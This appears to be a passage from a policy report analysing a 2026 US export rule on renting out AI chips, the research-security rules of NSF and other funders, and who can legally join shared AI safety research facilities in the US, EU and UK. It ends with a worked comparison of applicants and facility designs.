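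Visitors are harder to classify. If a scholar from Beijing spends a year in Toronto working on her host's project, the computing power is for the host. But if she uses her Toronto account to run experiments for her laboratory at home, the facility is indirectly providing computing power to a Chinese university. One visitor will rarely need 750 chips, so the distinction matters mainly for the facility's running total. Whether to admit her also depends on other rules, which the next section covers.

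Data centers inside the United States appear to be outside section 744.24. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confusingly describes the control as covering data centers "wherever located" but refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary. The license requirement supports the narrower reading because it applies only to an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and a supplier that delivers chips to Virginia makes none of these. Remote use by a Chinese customer is not itself listed as an export, though BIS could control it if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

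A facility in California that runs its own servers can therefore let a Chinese university use them without a license under this section. The facility still can't knowingly provide computing services to certain weapons programs or military-intelligence users. If it rents chips in Norway instead, the Norwegian provider will want to know who the facility's users are, because the rule also covers indirect access.

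### The case for the rule

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for AI, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues mainly that the rule aligns remote access with the existing controls on shipping chips. This is persuasive because a developer that rents 96,000 chips in Malaysia can train the same model as one that owns them in Shanghai, so a control on shipments alone mostly changes where the training happens. BIS says such models could help a military develop weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation.

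Supporters in Congress had wanted such a rule for some time. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, chairman John Moolenaar calls the rule an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands".

The rule also does little harm to small research projects. BIS can slow a Chinese developer's biggest training runs by controlling large amounts of computing power, without requiring a license every time a provider rents one server to a student. This seems a better design than the former control on model weights, which could have required a license for a single visiting researcher.

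### Objections to the rule

Some critics object to how the government made the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the Commerce Department used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. This may help explain why the text is unclear about something as basic as whether universities count, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

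Data center operators also object, because many bought chips and signed contracts when BIS's published opinions allowed them to serve Chinese customers. They now have 90 days to get a license, and Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier arrangements. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

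The limit may also be easy to avoid for some kinds of work. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers. Training one large model across them would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but each site could run a finished model for customers, or generate training data with it, on its own.

Providers may sell the chips they can no longer rent out. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule, and that GPU Mart attributed a surge in sales to it. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. If many of these chips end up in China, the government will have lost oversight, because a cloud company could monitor the customers who rented them but nobody monitors the new owners. But the evidence comes from people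 in the trade, and servers are harder to move than rental contracts.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

Early reports suggest that Chinese developers depend heavily on rented chips. People familiar with Moonshot's plans expect the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

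These forecasts came from anonymous sources a week after the rule took effect, and other factors were already having an effect. One source attributed part of Zhipu's delay to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. Nvidia had also begun to limit overseas rentals before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers and that black-market prices for a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million.

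The hourly price of renting a B300, by contrast, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index that The Business Times cites. Meanwhile, Asian data centers looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Falling rents and expensive black-market hardware are what one would expect if Chinese customers were losing access to rentals but still wanted chips. But a 7 percent fall over a few weeks could have other explanations.

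Chinese developers are also finding ways to use less computing power. On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If that approach keeps working, the rule will slow Chinese developers less than Moonshot's forecast implies. Existing providers can keep serving their Chinese customers until mid-February while they seek licenses, so any large loss of computing power should come only after that.

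## Who may join a shared safety research facility

US export law seldom requires a facility that has lawfully obtained its chips and models to turn away someone who wants to study published weights and publish the results. The large public facilities are stricter than the law requires, mostly because a government paid for the computers and wants researchers in its own country to use them.

### Citizenship, residence and employer

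A Chinese citizen who lives in Toronto on a work permit and works remotely for a laboratory in London could count as Chinese, Canadian or British, depending on which rule applies.

- **Citizenship** matters most for deemed exports. If she visits California and an engineer shows her unpublished technology, the engineer has exported it to China.
- **Residence** matters for ordinary exports and for Treasury's sanctions on Iran. A file that someone sends to her home is an export to Canada, though letting her read it there can also be a deemed reexport to China. An Iranian citizen who has settled in Toronto is generally outside the sanctions that would apply if he lived in Tehran.
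- **Employer** matters for the Entity List and for the November 2026 rule on renting out chips. Neither is a problem for her, because her laboratory is British and unlisted.

A facility that asked applicants only for their nationality would wrongly flag a Chinese citizen with a green card, who can receive controlled technology without a license. It would also miss a Canadian who works for a listed Chinese university.

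### American facilities

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers free computing, data and model access donated by federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American academic research, coordinates it. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that all users must work through an eligible organization physically based in the United States, which rules out an American at Oxford. Users don't need US citizenship, except for a few resources such as some restricted federal facilities, so a Chinese citizen at the University of Michigan can apply for most resources.

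NAIRR suits safety research fairly well. Its priorities include interpretability, security and trust, and it offers services from Anthropic and OpenAI and chips for running open models. But researchers must make their results openly available, so a confidential study of a closed model wouldn't qualify.

These limits are terms of the program, not requirements of export law. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that individual resources may have their own eligibility rules, so a researcher can qualify for NAIRR but not for one company's model. In September 2026, NSF set up an operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to turn the pilot into a lasting program.

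NSF also funds ACCESS, which allocates time on supercomputers at American universities. A project's leader must be based in the United States but may add colleagues abroad. The leader must play a substantive role and can't act as a proxy for a foreign researcher. ACCESS doesn't support proprietary or confidential work.

In October 2025, ACCESS (2025) announced that, to comply with updated NSF policy, users must not be "associated with" anything on five lists. They include the Entity List and the list of state sponsors of terrorism, which includes Iran. The others cover Chinese companies linked to the military, and foreign universities and institutes that the Defense Department considers a security concern.

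It is easy to tell whether someone is associated with a listed company, but much harder with a country. An Iranian doctoral student in Michigan is a citizen of a listed state, though she neither lives nor works there. The rule probably lets her use ACCESS, because ACCESS's other rules depend on institutional affiliation. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025), for instance, requires all users to have an email address from the institution they name. But ACCESS hasn't defined the phrase, so a cautious administrator might refuse her.

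ACCESS also excludes retired, self-employed and otherwise unaffiliated people, even as collaborators on someone else's project. In AI safety, where some researchers work independently on short grants, this exclusion could matter as much as the nationality rules.

Some members of Congress think these rules are too loose. In January 2026, Representative Moolenaar complained that Chinese institutions appeared to be eligible for ACCESS, including the military's National University of Defense Technology. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026) reports that its journalists found dozens of Chinese institutions in the login page's menu. This is weak evidence, because academic sign-in systems often list universities from around the world, and a listing doesn't show that anyone there has an account. Moolenaar asked NSF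 for records of actual approvals and projects, which would be much more informative.

Of existing facilities, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) comes closest to one built for studying the inside of models. Northeastern University developed it with NSF support, and it runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that users can examine and change every step of an open model's computation, whereas a company's chatbot gives them only answers. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models including Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

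NDIF's computers are open to education and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Export law doesn't require this limit because the weights are public, so the limit most likely comes from NSF's funding. NDIF's software, NNsight, is available worldwide for people to run on their own hardware. This helps with work on small models, but Llama-3.1-405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100s. A researcher in Nairobi would need a larger machine, a compressed copy of the model, or a US collaborator.

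### European and British facilities

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys and runs supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, offers free computing time through its AI Factories. Companies can apply to an industrial program, and a separate call for science and collaborative projects is also open to universities, research institutes and public authorities. Eligibility depends on where the applicant is established or located. For the machines it acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, Israel, Tunisia and Ukraine. The United States, Canada and China are not on the list.

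A Chinese citizen at a university in Munich can therefore apply, but a German at a university in California can't. The country list reflects who funds the machines and which countries have joined EU research programs. The AI Factories offer computing and technical support rather than a fixed set of models, so a safety team would normally bring its own open weights. Users have to acknowledge the facility in their publications and report on their work.

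Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has a similar approach. According to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, all projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, offered UK-based researchers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer through its *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026. The call's priorities were scientific fields such as fusion and medicine, and did not include AI safety.

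A small safety team may do better with the Gateway route. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* says this route offers researchers at UK organizations up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months. A project using eight GPUs could run continuously for 1,250 hours, or about 52 days. AIRR provides computing but no models or money.

These British limits are also the policy of the funder, UKRI. Applicants to its open access call had to complete a section on "trusted research", the British term for managing the security risks of international work, so that UKRI could consider foreign partners case by case. UKRI also reserves the right to pause a project when the government urgently needs the computers.

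The government AI institutes have better access to closed models, but outsiders can't easily share it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. It doesn't appear to have a scheme for sharing that access with independent researchers. The UK AI Security Institute funds outside work through its Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 and opened to researchers in other countries. The project offers grants and cloud computing, but not the institute's access to closed models.

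### Research-security rules

American funders set grant conditions to stop foreign governments from exploiting the research. These conditions can exclude someone whom export law would allow to join.

Since 2 December 2025, senior staff on new NSF proposals have had to certify that they have completed research security training, according to NSF (2025). NSF's *Policies and Procedures* also bars them from "malign" foreign talent recruitment programs. According to the University of Pittsburgh's guidance, a program is malign if it has both bad terms and a sponsor linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Pitt gives the example of a contract that a researcher can leave only in extraordinary circumstances. An ordinary visiting lectureship in Beijing would not necessarily count as malign.

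In July 2026, NSF announced a much broader ban, the *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. Nobody could use NSF funds to collaborate on research with an organization on a US restricted-party list, or with that organization's employees. Senior staff on an award also couldn't hold a position at such an organization or accept research support from it. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes this as a change from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

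NSF plans to introduce the ban, along with new general guidance for grants, in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* (2026) reported that NSF had already started incorporating the restrictions.

RPI's *General Research Security Requirements*, guidance from an American technical university, points out that the new NSF ban on collaborations applies to listed organizations and not to institutions solely because of their country. A Chinese citizen at an American university is not covered unless she also works for a listed organization. The rule is narrower than the news summary in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026), which said that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions.

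It is less clear what NSF means by collaboration. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warns that the term could include joint publications, visiting scholars, shared data and projects across several institutions. Two teams that use the same supercomputer for unrelated work probably aren't collaborating. But an engineer on an NSF grant who spends a week helping a researcher from a listed university design an experiment almost certainly is.

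Universities are likely to interpret the ban broadly because mistakes could be expensive. They would have to certify compliance in each proposal, and a reckless false certification can lead to penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Even before the ban, Shaw (2024) told Harvard staff in *Collaborations with Institutions Active on Federal Restricted Party Lists* that questions about working with students and visiting scholars from listed institutions had become more frequent.

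Defense funding adds further restrictions. According to the AAU, an association of research universities, Congress has barred Defense Department funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on one of the department's lists. A single joint safety project with a listed institution could therefore endanger defense grants elsewhere in the university. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln also told researchers who have or expect defense funding to stop using Anthropic's models. In a shared facility, an American with defense funding might therefore have to avoid Claude, while a Brazilian visitor without it could still use the model.

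A 2022 law also bars listed Chinese military companies from every program of NSF's technology directorate, according to NSF's *Person or entity of concern prohibition*.

NSF says its new ban is needed because other ways of managing the risk are insufficient. Collaboration passes on skills that papers don't, so the ban could have some effect even when the models are public. But BIS permits fundamental research with listed universities, which is most of what NSF would block. Blocking joint research on how to detect deception in a public model seems to have little security benefit, and the United States also has an interest in Chinese laboratories adopting the method.

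### Refusing people by citizenship

A facility that admits only US citizens to avoid these problems is likely to violate the Immigration and Nationality Act, which bars most employers with at least four workers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit. The ban protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders. It does not apply when a law, regulation or government contract requires the discrimination.

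The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't treat green-card holders, refugees or people granted asylum as foreign persons, so they rarely give an employer a legal reason to exclude them. An advertisement for "US citizens only, due to export controls" is therefore more restrictive than export law requires. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that its export compliance checks discriminated against non-citizens. Among other things, the company had required green-card holders to show a foreign passport.

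People on work or student visas don't have the same protection against discrimination by citizenship status, so an employer has more freedom to reject them if hiring them would require an export license. It still can't reject people because of national origin. If a facility hires Indian engineers on visas but turns away Chinese ones for a project that uses only public models, it will struggle to give a lawful reason.

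Most members of a shared facility would be users rather than employees, so laws other than employment law apply to them. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin in programs that receive federal funds. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that requiring employees to be citizens is not in itself national-origin discrimination, though employers can't use the requirement to disguise such discrimination. Courts might well interpret Title VI the same way. An older civil rights law on contracts may also protect non-citizens, but courts disagree about how far it restricts private organizations.

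A facility can reduce the legal risk by deciding which projects involve controlled material, then asking everyone who applies to those projects the same questions about their status. It should choose applicants on merit before looking at the answers. Applicants to projects that use only published material don't need to state their citizenship for export purposes, but the facility still needs to know where they live and work. British facilities have a further reason for caution because the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race.

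### Five applicants and two projects

Suppose a nonprofit facility in California runs its own servers and offers two projects. In project A, researchers study published weights with public code and intend to publish everything. In project B, a developer lets researchers study a closed model on the facility's servers. They see raw activations, private code and design notes, which they must keep confidential. All of this material is EAR99, and BIS has not sent the developer a letter.

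The first two columns of results apply when no federal grant is involved. The last applies when the facility runs project A on ACCESS computers with an eligible American leader.

| Applicant | Project A | Project B | Project A on ACCESS computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen at a US university | Allowed: the material is outside the EAR | Allowed: a deemed export to China, but EAR99 technology needs no license | Allowed: the employer is American |
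| Employee of a Chinese university on the Entity List | Allowed: fundamental research with public inputs | License needed: any unpublished technology goes to a listed organization | Barred by ACCESS |
| Zhipu employee | Allowed for most topics; unsettled for work on cyberattacks, which might support military intelligence | License needed, and BIS would presume denial | Barred by ACCESS |
| Canadian at a British institute | Allowed: the material is outside the EAR | Allowed: EAR99 technology can go to Britain without a license | Allowed as a collaborator |
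| Researcher living in Iran | License needed from Treasury for computing and staff help; unsettled for the weights alone | License needed: unpublished technology and services would both go to Iran | Barred by ACCESS |

The researcher in Iran is the only applicant who needs a license for project A. Downloading the weights may fall under the sanctions exemption for informational materials, but giving him computer time or an engineer's help is a service. Treasury has general licenses for some internet services and academic exchanges with Iran, but they don't clearly cover research computing. If he moved to Boston for a postdoctoral job, he could normally join project A at once. For project B, the facility would have to check the rules on releasing technology to Iranian nationals.

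Project B's access is much less secure. All five applicants are foreign persons, so a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which excluded even its own foreign staff, could mean that the Canadian also needs a license. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of exempted organizations "at any time", so even an exempted facility could lose access halfway through an experiment.

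Even without a letter, the developer can refuse anyone. It would be very unlikely to show its private code to an employee of Zhipu, a competitor, so it might never have to consider a license. It might also reject the Chinese citizen at the American university. The EAR wouldn't require that rejection, so whether it is lawful depends on the developer's reasons and the discrimination laws that apply.

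The planned NSF ban would have much the same effect on project A as the ACCESS rules. If an NSF grant paid for the project, the facility could not include the listed university's employee or the Zhipu employee, even if the project used only private computers.

### Designs that widen membership

**Studying only open models** is the simplest way to admit more people. Everyone in the table except the researcher in Iran could then join a privately funded facility without a license. Researchers could also do things that developers rarely allow with closed models, such as removing parts of the network or comparing saved versions from different stages of training.

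The main drawback of using only open models is that the facility couldn't study the strongest models. That matters less than it did in 2024, because open models have narrowed the gap with closed ones. But some safety questions concern a particular company's product. A team that finds a flaw in an open model can't tell whether Claude has it too, and it can't test the filters and monitoring that a developer puts around a hosted model.

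Separating the projects lets a facility keep project B without excluding people from project A. Each project would have its own accounts, storage and meetings, and only approved people could enter the restricted area. Research on closed models could continue, and most members would never need an export review.

The drawback is that colleagues can't talk freely. Suppose a member of project A develops a deception detector and wants to know why it fails on the closed model. The project B team could run her published code and tell her the final score once they are free to publish it, but the activations that would explain the failure might stay confidential. Support staff who work on both projects also have to remember what they may say to whom. At a facility with only three engineers, this might be harder than securing the files.

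BIS excludes from its export controls information that a university releases in a catalog course or an associated teaching laboratory, so a facility at a university could teach its general methods to students of any nationality. The exclusion wouldn't permit a lecturer to hand out a developer's confidential notes, which a contract would normally protect anyway.

**Hosted access without weights** would let more people study a closed model. A researcher sends in code, the facility runs it alongside the model, and she receives only the results that the developer agrees to release. If those results contain no unpublished technology, even an employee of a listed university might be able to take part. The legal position is less certain than for project A because the law on hosted access is unsettled.

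The amount of information lost can be enormous. Suppose she runs her detector on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, using one layer that produces 8,000 numbers per token. The layer produces:

10,000 × 500 × 8,000 = 4 × 10^10 numbers

At two bytes each, that is 80 gigabytes. If the facility returns one score per conversation, she gets 10,000 numbers. They are enough to test whether the detector works, but far too few to reconstruct the layer's weights. But she would not see patterns she hadn't thought to look for, and researchers often discover what a model is doing by noticing such patterns. The facility could let her request more detail in stages, though each request would take staff time and reveal her plans to the developer.

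Sites in several countries can admit people whom a single national facility would exclude. A Canadian in Britain could use AIRR, a Chinese citizen in Michigan could use NAIRR, and a team in Munich could use an AI Factory. They could all run the same open model and exchange public code and results. A site in Beijing could serve researchers at Chinese universities, but Americans with NSF grants would have to be careful about joint work with listed universities.

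Using separate sites duplicates equipment and staff, and each site may be too small to run the largest models. Experiments are also harder to reproduce when the sites use different chips and software. American rules on closed weights and advanced chips still apply to a foreign site.

For a new facility in the United States, the best arrangement is probably a large, privately funded open-model project and a small, separate project for closed models. NSF money could pay for clearly separate work that meets its conditions. If the facility accepted NSF money for everything, it would get more computers but lose the listed university's researchers from project A too. Other safety researchers have especially few chances to work with them.
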